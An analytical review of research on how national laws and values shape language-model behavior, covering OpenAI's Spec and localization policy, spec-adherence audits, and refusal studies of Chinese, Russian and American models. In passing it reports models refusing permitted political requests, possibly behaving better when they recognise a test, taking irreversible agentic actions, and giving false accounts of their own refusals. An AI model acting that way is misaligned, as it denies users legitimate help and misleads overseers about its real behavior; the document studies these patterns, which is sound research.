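OpenAI's usage policies are separate from the Spec and bind the customer. The Spec allows a model to write a persuasive speech for an election candidate. The usage policies, as the October 2025 Spec describes them, prohibit customers from political campaigning and from generating political messages at scale. A campaign that ordered thousands of speeches would break the policies even if the model followed the Spec every time. OpenAI would have to catch the campaign by monitoring its account, and a researcher who only counted refusals would not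 detect the ban.

Some of the red lines also depend on facts that aren't available to the model. An agency could ask a model to summarize messages one at a time without revealing that they came from mass surveillance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer.

### National versions of ChatGPT

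OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the company's policy on national versions. A national version may sound different from the standard one, but OpenAI rules out any change to the "substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify any information it adds.

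These promises conflict when a law prohibits stating a fact. Leaving out one side's casualties in a civil war changes the balance of an answer, even if the answer includes a notice about the omission. The Spec puts the law first, because its limit on localization has an exception for legal compliance. Read literally, the exception covers even root-level rules, although the red lines on matters such as persecution apply everywhere.

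Because of this exception, it matters a lot whether a national value is only declared or also made law. Suppose a government declares respect for the monarchy to be a national value. Under OpenAI's policy, the declaration alone could make ChatGPT more polite about the king. If parliament then made it a crime to insult him, OpenAI could remove content, but a minister's private request would not be enough for that.

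A notice that cited a law would help researchers connect a national rule to a deployed model's answer more directly than almost any other evidence, because the notice would be part of the answer.

The 2026 Spec may give national rules and customs somewhat more influence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of root-level rules. Newsroom America reports new defaults on following relevant social norms. Both changes can bring in a country's values without naming the country, and the model may have to judge which laws and norms are relevant.

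Three days after OpenAI published its localization policy, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) described a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was reportedly building with G42 for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI would use post-training to teach it the local dialect and restrict its content in line with Emirati law and values. The standard ChatGPT would remain available. eWeek cites a Semafor report in which a person involved said one goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's."

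If that description is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. A political line would change the balance of facts, and a slant in emphasis leaves out nothing obvious that a notice could report. But the claim comes from one unnamed person and is evidence only of what somebody wanted, so it doesn't show how the product answers. Researchers could put the same questions about the monarchy to the Emirati and standard versions, which would be an unusually clean comparison if both came from the same original model.

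OpenAI's pilot in Estonia, which adapts ChatGPT to local curricula and teaching methods for students, is less contentious. According to OpenAI, its education product reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers there in its first year.

OpenAI uses the language of national values to promote its work with governments. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that the company promised AI rooted in democratic values when it launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. In its security principles for the program, OpenAI says it aims to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". The red lines, which relate more directly to the models, don't use the word "democratic".

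### Why a principle doesn't settle an answer

Even if a developer copied a declared value into its specification word for word, much of the model's behavior would remain undetermined. General principles rarely settle how they should be applied, as Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. Two principles may conflict, a principle may be too broad for the case, or the facts may be unclear. The judgment may then fall to the person who writes instructions for raters, the rater who picks the better of two answers, or in effect the model.

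Razeghi relies on a study by Buyl and colleagues of preference data, the pairs of answers with the better one labeled that developers use in post-training. Buyl and colleagues distinguished consensus, where all relevant principles favor the same answer, from conflict, where at least two principles favor different answers, and indifference, where no principle decides between the answers. A large portion of the data involved conflict or indifference. Raters sometimes disagreed even when the principles didn't conflict, and the principle that usually took priority in a conflict varied between datasets and raters.

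For example, a user might ask whether to join an unauthorized protest. A principle of helpfulness favors explaining the law and the risks, while a principle of avoiding harm may favor declining to advise. The label records only which answer the rater preferred. If a government declared that AI must be helpful and safe, the developer could say that it already trained for both, whichever answer the rater chose.

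Razeghi draws a consequence for testing. Many tests use a fixed set of answers that someone wrote in advance. In real use, a model writes its own answers, and it may ask a question or refuse. If *R*(use) and *R*(test) are the shares of answers that break a principle in each setting, then

|*R*(use) − *R*(test)| ≤ *TV*

where *TV*, the total-variation distance, is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any group of answers.

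Suppose none of the fixed answers is a refusal or a question, and 5% of them break a principle. In use, the model refuses or asks a question 30% of the time and otherwise gives the same mix of answers as in the test, so the distance is 0.3. The true rate is 3.5% if none of the refusals and questions break the principle and 33.5% if all of them do, but the test result would be 5% in both cases.

### What worked examples can settle

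OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It writes that often "there is no one morally correct answer" on which everyone can agree, and that intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which trade-offs to make. OpenAI therefore adds detail to its principles, somewhat as court rulings add detail to a constitution. The Spec lists considerations for gray areas and gives short examples of good and bad answers.

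In one example in the October 2025 version, a user asks for an ad for a roommate in Brooklyn with the condition "No white people". The model should write the ad but leave out that condition. In another example, the condition is "No parents", and the model should include it. A reader could not derive this boundary from the word "fairness" alone. Given both examples, two raters would probably agree about an ad that excluded Christians, though perhaps not about one that excluded people over 60.

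OpenAI has also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. The company uses it partly to check whether models interpret the Spec as intended.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If honesty, safety and the user's wishes all favor the same reply, the example doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict.

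The examples leave less to judgment and let outsiders inspect some of the judgments, but they move the decision from raters to the Spec's writers. Dozens of OpenAI's staff have contributed text, and people from across the company approve the final version. So the company, rather than the government that declared a value such as fairness, interprets it when interpretation is needed.

Skeadas and colleagues would like a more public process. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta must respond publicly to each of the board's recommendations within 30 days. They note that Anthropic has not published an equivalent process for interpreting its constitution.

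### How often models break their own specifications

A 2026 audit, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, tested models against their developers' documents. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 tenets and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. They used an AI auditing agent, Petri, to pressure the models over several turns of conversation, and a second method to look for simpler failures that appear in a single reply. They checked each suspected violation against the document and compared the findings with what the companies had reported about their own models.

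They tested seven models for each document. The rates fell substantially over successive generations:

| Document | Earlier model | Violation rate | Later model | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o | 11.7% | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 3.6% |

The severity of the worst violation by a GPT model also fell from 10 out of 10 to 7. In most of the remaining failures, models denied being AI while playing a role a business had assigned them, took irreversible actions while working as agents, or invented figures with false precision.

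The figures can't show that Anthropic's models follow their rules better than OpenAI's models follow theirs, because the tenets differ. The figures also come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary users see a violation.

The researchers could not tell from outside why the rates fell. The companies may have trained the models on the documents more effectively, improved post-training in general, or produced models that recognize a test and behave better during it. Timing may also have contributed, because GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the researchers may have judged it partly by rules that OpenAI wrote later. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its own tests of older models, but considers the effect small.

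The audit is good evidence that models now follow their specifications more closely than before. It is much weaker evidence about national values, because an overall violation rate of 2% could still include frequent violations of the few tenets that resemble a declaration. Researchers could label the tenets that correspond to, say, the OECD principles and report a separate violation rate for them.

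A specification can also match a model because the developer changed the specification to fit the model. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, but when training produces behavior that contradicts the Spec, it may change either one. If a model became more neutral and OpenAI then updated the Spec to describe the change, a reader could easily think the Spec had caused it.

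### Reporting on adherence

Chan proposes that developers report regularly on how well their models follow their specifications. The report on each new model would give test results for every behavior in the specification, or explain why there are none. Developers would also publish results from real use and keep a public list of serious violations. They would state who is responsible for adherence and whether employees can blow the whistle on egregious violations.

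Current rules require much less. The American purchasing rules cover only truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Chan argues that the EU's Code probably requires developers to document adherence only for behavior related to systemic risks. The Code does not specify failure to follow the law as one of these risks, so a developer could tell its model to obey national law without having to give the AI Office evidence that it does.

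Requiring developers to publish adherence scores could make specifications worse, because a developer may replace a precise rule with a vague one or remove a rule its models often break. Chan also warns that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean little. But regular, dated scores for each behavior would give researchers measurements from before a new law or declaration, which they mostly lack.

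Chan suggests that businesses and institutions that adapt a model might write their own specifications. A government that commissioned a national version could publish one, showing which of its values it had asked the developer to include.

### By name or by resemblance

A close resemblance between a model specification and a national policy can wrongly suggest that the policy shaped the specification. The American order of July 2025 made truth-seeking a principle for federal purchases, and OpenAI's October 2025 Spec has a section called "Seek the truth together". But the Future of Life Institute's summary of the versions up to April 2025 already lists that section, so the order can't have been its source.

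Broader values are even harder to trace. Fairness appears in the OECD principles, the EU's guidelines and many company codes, and a developer could have taken it from any of them or from none. OpenAI also has commercial and legal reasons for its rules. One of the three goals in the October 2025 Spec is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm".

OpenAI's public record of changes to the Spec could settle some cases if an entry gave a law or declaration as the reason for a change. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the October 2026 entries cover the removal of most detailed style rules and new principles on social norms and on helping users decide for themselves. The last principle closely resembles the "human agency" of the OECD and the EU, but KIberblick's account mentions neither as a source.

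## Comparisons of models built in different countries

Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics much more often than American models do. Researchers have found this gap with different questions and methods since 2023, so it is well established. How much of it China's rules caused is less certain, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training text, makers and customers.

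### 145 questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Its 145 questions all took the form "Please tell me about", followed by a subject such as the reporter Gao Yu. The subjects came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

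Pan and Xu ran 100 conversations with each model in Chinese and 100 in English, asking every question once per conversation. But they questioned Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, only in Chinese and in fewer conversations. The table gives results for the Chinese questions, with answer lengths from their supplement.

| Model | Refusal rate | Average length without refusals (characters) | Completely inaccurate |
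| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | 36% | About 400 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% | About 250 | About 18% |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% | 447 | About 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (US, 2023) | 0% | About 515 | About 6% |
| GPT-4 (US, 2023) | Below 3% | About 385 | 6–10% |
| GPT-4o (US, 2025) | 0% | About 980 | 6–10% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version (US, 2023) | 2.8% | 328 | Not scored |

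The refusal rates are the clearest result, and answer length is weaker evidence. Pan and Xu report that even after they removed the refusals, the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, but the difference depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote far more than any other model. ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote at least as much as GPT-4.

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. Some answers disputed the question's premise or left out the main point, and others were invented. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

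Of the Chinese models, only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were clearly less accurate than the American models. BaiChuan's rate of completely inaccurate answers, 8%, is low partly because it refused so often. If that figure is a share of all its replies, about 21% of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate. Pan and Xu acknowledge that wrong answers can also come from a lack of training text on a subject. The answer about Liu Xiaobo seems more likely to come from ignorance than obedience, since a company that wanted to hide him would probably have its model refuse.

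### Three checks on other explanations

Pan and Xu first checked whether Chinese training text could explain the refusals. If it did, the models should refuse much less when asked in English. They did refuse less, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This result weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because what a model learns from text in one language can affect its answers in another.

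A separate analysis covered 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the Chinese government allows people to discuss or publicizes itself, including Xi Jinping, the charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese and American models differed much less on these. This is good evidence against general caution or weak technology as the main cause of the differences on more sensitive questions, since a model too weak to describe a dissident should also struggle with the charity law.

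The result for the 30 subjects is weaker evidence against training text as the explanation. Pan and Xu chose the subjects by their own judgment and confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine had information about them. Subjects that people can find on Baidu are probably better covered in the Chinese web pages that developers use for training. A model trained on censored text, with no further restriction, might therefore do better on these 30 questions. But BaiChuan usually declined to answer the full set of questions, which censored text alone would not easily explain.

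The third check compared models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before that date, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterward. The American models showed little difference between the two periods. This is a weak difference-in-differences because the Chinese "before" group contains one model, and a different company made each of the later ones. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate. Some summaries leave ChatGLM out. For example, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, gives the Chinese refusal rates as 30% to 60%.

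Pan and Xu conclude that regulation "may be an important factor" but say they have not established causation. They observed finished models and did not compare any Chinese company's models before and after the rules. Their checks show that the other explanations can't account for the whole gap, but each could account for part of it. Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems with an experiment that changes only the country named in a request.

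### Political figures and the Russian models

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Russia, France and Israel. They prompted 14 model configurations with "Tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals, probably because most of the figures are not very controversial.

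The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen also refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others.

Noels and colleagues sorted refusals by their likely mechanism. If a model gave an identical refusal to many different questions, they assumed that a filter had inserted it. If the wording varied, they assumed that the model had learned to refuse in post-training. GigaChat and YandexGPT gave many identical refusals, which suggests a filter. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search page.

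The researchers name no Russian rule that would explain YandexGPT's refusals to discuss politicians. Russia belongs to the G20, but nothing in the G20's AI principles would lead a company to block a politician's biography. Russia's general speech laws are a more plausible cause. Since March 2022, people there have risked prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces, and a company might decide that it was safer not to discuss politicians at all. This is a guess about motive, and it doesn't explain everything, because YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which fits general caution or poor Spanish better than a Russian law.

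With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused to answer more often than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. No American law required this, so Google probably wanted to avoid controversy. Since a company can restrict answers about its own country's politicians without a state order, the same pattern in Russian or Chinese models doesn't prove that a rule caused it.

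Refusal counts can also miss restrictions. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out accusations or praise that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The evidence is thin, however. In the comparison of alleged crimes, for example, at least 80% of the models agreed on only nine of the 57 people born in China.

### Separating the model from the filter

The best evidence on filters in Chinese LLM services comes from Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues' *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). In March 2025 they asked five chat services 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also recorded the data sent between each service and their browser, which let them see text that the service sent but then hid from the user.

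For example, when asked in English who the leader of China was, Qwen wrote a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the service replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. The restriction therefore came entirely from the service's filter. Pan and Xu, who used the developer interface instead of the chat apps, found that Chinese models seldom refused questions about China's leaders. Users of the apps may therefore encounter more restrictions than Pan and Xu measured.

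Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. Experts had chosen the questions to trigger censorship, so these rates are far higher than in ordinary use. They exclude refusals that the models themselves wrote. Doubao's count may be low because its model is more restrictive and the service relies less on its filter.

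Services were very consistent about which user questions they blocked, but not about which model answers they blocked. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer at least once, it did so on all five attempts in only 29. A tester who asks each question once will miss many of these blocks.

R1dacted, a study described by CEIAS, found that DeepSeek-R1 still censored answers when researchers ran it on their own computers. So DeepSeek restricts both the model and the service, but these results don't show how much each contributes, because Ablove and colleagues tested a service running a different model, DeepSeek-V3, and used different questions.

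Testing a model through the company's interface for developers doesn't ensure that the results reflect the model alone either. Noels and colleagues received error messages from DeepSeek's interface that suggest it also has a filter. Anzen Research, which audited Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, similarly warns that some of the refusal figures in its audit measure the provider's behavior as well as the model's.

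*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chat services with questions in Chinese, using accounts set to New York. All three still kept strictly to Beijing's official positions. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so the companies may be applying the restrictions more widely than the rules require, perhaps because running one system for everyone is cheaper.

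Researchers disagree about how well the restrictions survive when other developers build on a Chinese model. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that such developers "struggled to remove" the party's guidance of opinion. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model that developers distilled from one of DeepSeek's by training it on that model's output. The original answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed. Both reports could be right, because a developer who adapts the original model's weights starts with its refusals, while one who distills it may collect only its answers about mathematics and code.

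### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, measures how often models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights, so the filter on DeepSeek's own service can't have caused the difference.

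That November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the September report. It presents the results as a measure of censorship, although agreeing with a talking point is different from refusing to discuss a topic.

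CAISI, the evaluator, has an interest in the result. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tests of Chinese models "for alignment with CCP talking points and censorship", as Lingua Sinica reported. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". The AI developer Eric Hartford objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that outsiders could not reproduce its private benchmarks.

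Hartford is right that a test built around one government's talking points can detect only one kind of slant. A fairer design would also measure how often each model repeats misleading American claims. But CAISI's main finding agrees with those of academic researchers outside the US government, although Pan and Xu disclose owning shares in American technology companies. The government's interest has probably had more effect on what CAISI tests and when it publishes than on the scores. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because Commerce officials were indecisive.

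CAISI's results also help with comparisons between successive models from one company, which remove some of the differences between companies and countries. According to China Media Project (2025), the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, was the most strictly controlled model the company had released. The update came out during the internet regulator's campaign against misuse of AI, so tighter enforcement may have contributed. The trend did not continue with the later V3.1. CAISI had tested both models by December 2025, when it still described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

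CAISI has since published less on this subject. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capabilities and cost (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards, but not party narratives.

### Chinese models in 2026

CEIAS tested four newer Chinese models in April 2026. The researcher asked 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from cooking to human rights, first in English and then in Mandarin. Claude, an American model, scored how far each answer drifted from the country in the question toward China or its official positions. The table shows the share of answers with substantial drift on the ten most sensitive topics.

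| Model | English | Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

These figures exclude questions about Taiwan, on which the models did much worse. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Qwen gave poor answers to 97.5% of the Taiwan questions, compared with 50% for GLM-5.

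CEIAS thinks that China's rules probably caused the drift. That is plausible for answers about Taiwan, since the rules forbid undermining national unity. It is less obvious for answers about human rights in Estonia, because no rule requires a model to bring up China when a user asks about another country. Companies may have trained their models to treat topics such as human rights as sensitive regardless of the country, which would be an unintended effect of the rules.

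The test included no American models, so it can't show how much the drift depends on where a model was built. CEIAS also asked each question only once per language and used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosting companies. CEIAS acknowledges that some of these companies may add their own system prompts or run modified models.

In August 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested seven Chinese chatbots and a comparison group of ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time (Mediaweek, 2026). Each round of the test uses only ten claims, so a different choice of claims could easily change the result.

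In a 2025 test of five Chinese chatbots, NewsGuard found almost the same behavior in English and Mandarin and concluded that the companies had built it into the models. CEIAS and CAISI both found large differences between the languages, which suggests that training text also matters. Osmonbekov (2026) reported a similar difference in American models in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which did not need a Chinese regulator's approval, gave answers closer to Beijing's positions in Chinese than in English.

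In an audit described by StopFake, DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Russian training text might explain why only the Russian answers did this, but Chinese content rules don't.

The differences between Chinese companies are harder to explain by national rules or training text. All four developers in the CEIAS test are subject to the same law and probably use much of the same Chinese text, yet Kimi's rate in Mandarin was about six times Qwen's. GLM-5, made by ChatGLM's developer Zhipu, drifted least of the four in English nearly three years after the rules took effect. This makes it somewhat more likely that ChatGLM's low refusal rate in 2023 reflected Zhipu's choices as well as the model's release date.

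## Experiments that vary the country in the prompt or the training data

Some researchers avoid the problems of comparing different companies' models by keeping the model the same and changing one thing, such as the country in a request, the language of a question or the training text. These experiments show that Chinese models refuse far more political requests about China than about other places, and that American models do the same to a smaller extent. They also suggest that Chinese state media influences how American models describe China. But none of the experiments varies a rule about AI, so they can't show how much of this behavior comes from such rules.

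### The same request in three places

Liu and colleagues wrote requests from an ordinary citizen about 18 policies, including minimum wages and campus speech. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In one case, the user wanted help with a peaceful sit-in in Chongqing and Changsha, in Boston and Denver, or in the invented towns of Mapleton and Springdale. They gave the requests, in English, to ten models. The table shows the refusal rates.

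| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For the Chinese models, moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised the refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. The increase ranged from 38 points for Doubao, which also refused most of the foreign requests, to 79 for DeepSeek. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in Canada but referred the user to official channels when the petition was in China. AI reviewers classified the answers, but people who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap.

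General caution can't explain such a large gap. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier test of DeepSeek-R1, could not rule out general caution as clearly. Its sensitive prompts contained the words "in China" and its baseline prompts did not, but the two sets also covered different topics.

The American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. This gap is harder to connect to Chinese rules, which don't apply to what an American company offers outside China. Subtracting it from the Chinese models' gap leaves 39 points, a rough estimate of how much of that gap is specific to Chinese developers. The estimate still includes the effect of any differences between the Chinese and American models' training text.

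The requests also carry different risks despite their identical wording. The prompts describe the sit-in as lawful, but Chinese authorities rarely permit protests, and someone who organized one in Chongqing could get into serious trouble. A model trained to protect users might therefore refuse more often for China even if the Interim Measures had not influenced its developer.

In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies was only 18 points, partly because the models refused less openly. About 23% of their political answers in Chinese were heavily qualified or evasive, compared with 2% in English. If these count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese is 32 points, still about half the gap in English.

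### Organizing a rally and writing an essay

The same experiment varied what the user wanted to do. Half the requests asked for help in organizing other people, for example for a strike or a petition, and half asked for help with something the user would write alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three settings:

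| The user's position | Writing alone | Organizing others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organizing others raised the refusal rate by 27 points on average, and asking for help with opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused to help with a rally for the government more often than with an essay against it.

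Liu and colleagues had predicted this from research by King, Pan and Roberts on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. A model that only protected the government's reputation would be expected to help the government's supporters.

The written rules only partly explain this result. Article 4 of the Interim Measures doesn't forbid a peaceful rally in support of a pension reform. But Article 17 covers services that could mobilize people, so companies know that mobilization worries the regulator. They may also have carried over habits from years of moderating social media. If so, the restriction would come more from older censorship than from the 2023 rules.

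When the user wanted to organize others, refusals rose by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but fell slightly for DeepSeek. For non-political activities, such as a book drive for a library, organizing raised refusals by only 8 points. The difference between the political and non-political effects, about 19 points, is statistically significant if the topics are treated as the independent units (p = 0.037), but not if the four models are (p = 0.26). The result is therefore good evidence about these four models but weaker evidence about Chinese models in general.

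Misclassifying critical essays as calls to action doesn't seem to be why the models refuse them. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi recognized that 95% of the critical writing tasks didn't involve organizing people. Yet they refused about a fifth of all the requests they had classified this way. Doubao usually refused even to classify a request about organizing people in China.

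Liu and colleagues are left with three explanations for why models refused to write critical essays. Developers may restrict too much because they are unsure what the regulator will accept, safety training on other subjects may have spilled over, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training text. The experiment can't distinguish between them. A high refusal rate also doesn't mean that a restriction is hard to get around.

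### What eight models can show

Liu and colleagues also compared models by developer country, as is conventional, but the results were much less conclusive. They used 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election or persecuting an ethnic group, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. Most people would want a model to refuse all of them.

| Model | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused | Difference (points) |
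| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100% | −3.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% | −8.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100% | −12.1 |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% | −20.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% | −10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% | −34.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% | −63.5 |

The average difference is −11.2 points for the Chinese models and −29.6 for the American ones, so the difference-in-differences is 18.4 points. This estimate depends almost entirely on two unusually lenient American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, so it is weak evidence that Chinese models are especially strict about politics. Without those two, the estimate falls to −0.9 points. GPT-5.5 and Claude look much like the Chinese models.

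A randomization test measures how often such a result would arise by chance. If a model's origin made no difference, any four of the eight models could equally well have been labeled "Chinese" and the other four "American", which gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 possible labelings. The researchers calculate the difference-in-differences for each labeling, and the p-value is the share of the 70 results that are at least as large as the real one.

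Swapping the labels of DeepSeek and Claude, for example, gives about 24 points, more than the 18.4 points from the real labels. Using the rates in the table, nine of the 70 labelings produce a result at least as large as the real one in the predicted direction, so the one-sided p-value is 9/70, or about 0.13. Liu and colleagues report a higher p-value of 0.243, or 17/70, probably because they also count results of that size in the opposite direction. With either p-value, chance could easily have produced the 18.4 points.

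The real labeling is one of the 70, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. To fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the real labeling must rank among the top three. With three models on each side there are only 20 labelings, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of exactly 0.05, which is not below the threshold. Asking each model more questions doesn't change these limits, because it improves the measurement of each model but doesn't add models.

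In a comparison of only eight models, a high p-value mostly reflects the small sample and is weak evidence that two countries' models are alike. Even a p-value of 0.014 would show only that refusals correlate with a model's country of origin, not that a law caused them.

The choice of Chinese model matters too. *R1dacted* (2025) also tested QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, on 10,030 sensitive prompts. QwQ clearly refused only 13 of them, mostly about the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Researchers whose only Chinese model was QwQ could have concluded that Chinese models hardly ever refuse.

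### Political criticism requested from Australia

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models treat governments differently according to their speech laws. In March 2026, researchers sent English prompts from Australia to ten commercial models. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, they asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about the leader, the government and other authorities.

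The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. Refusal rates for two other kinds of request did not differ significantly between the two groups of places. Models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups and declined more than 90% of requests to justify or satirize violence. The researchers had turned off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models.

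The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Several models cited foreign laws in their refusals. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the Thai king and wrote that doing so could violate laws against insulting the monarchy. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned Saudi laws on "public discourse and assembly", and Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticizing leaders could be illegal in China.

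### Foreign law, caution or training text

The refusals that cite a law seem to support the simplest explanation, that developers told their models to obey foreign speech laws everywhere. But a model's account of its own behavior is unreliable, as the Oversight Board stresses. For example, some of Claude Sonnet 4's refusals included the false statement that it didn't make protest material about any political leader.

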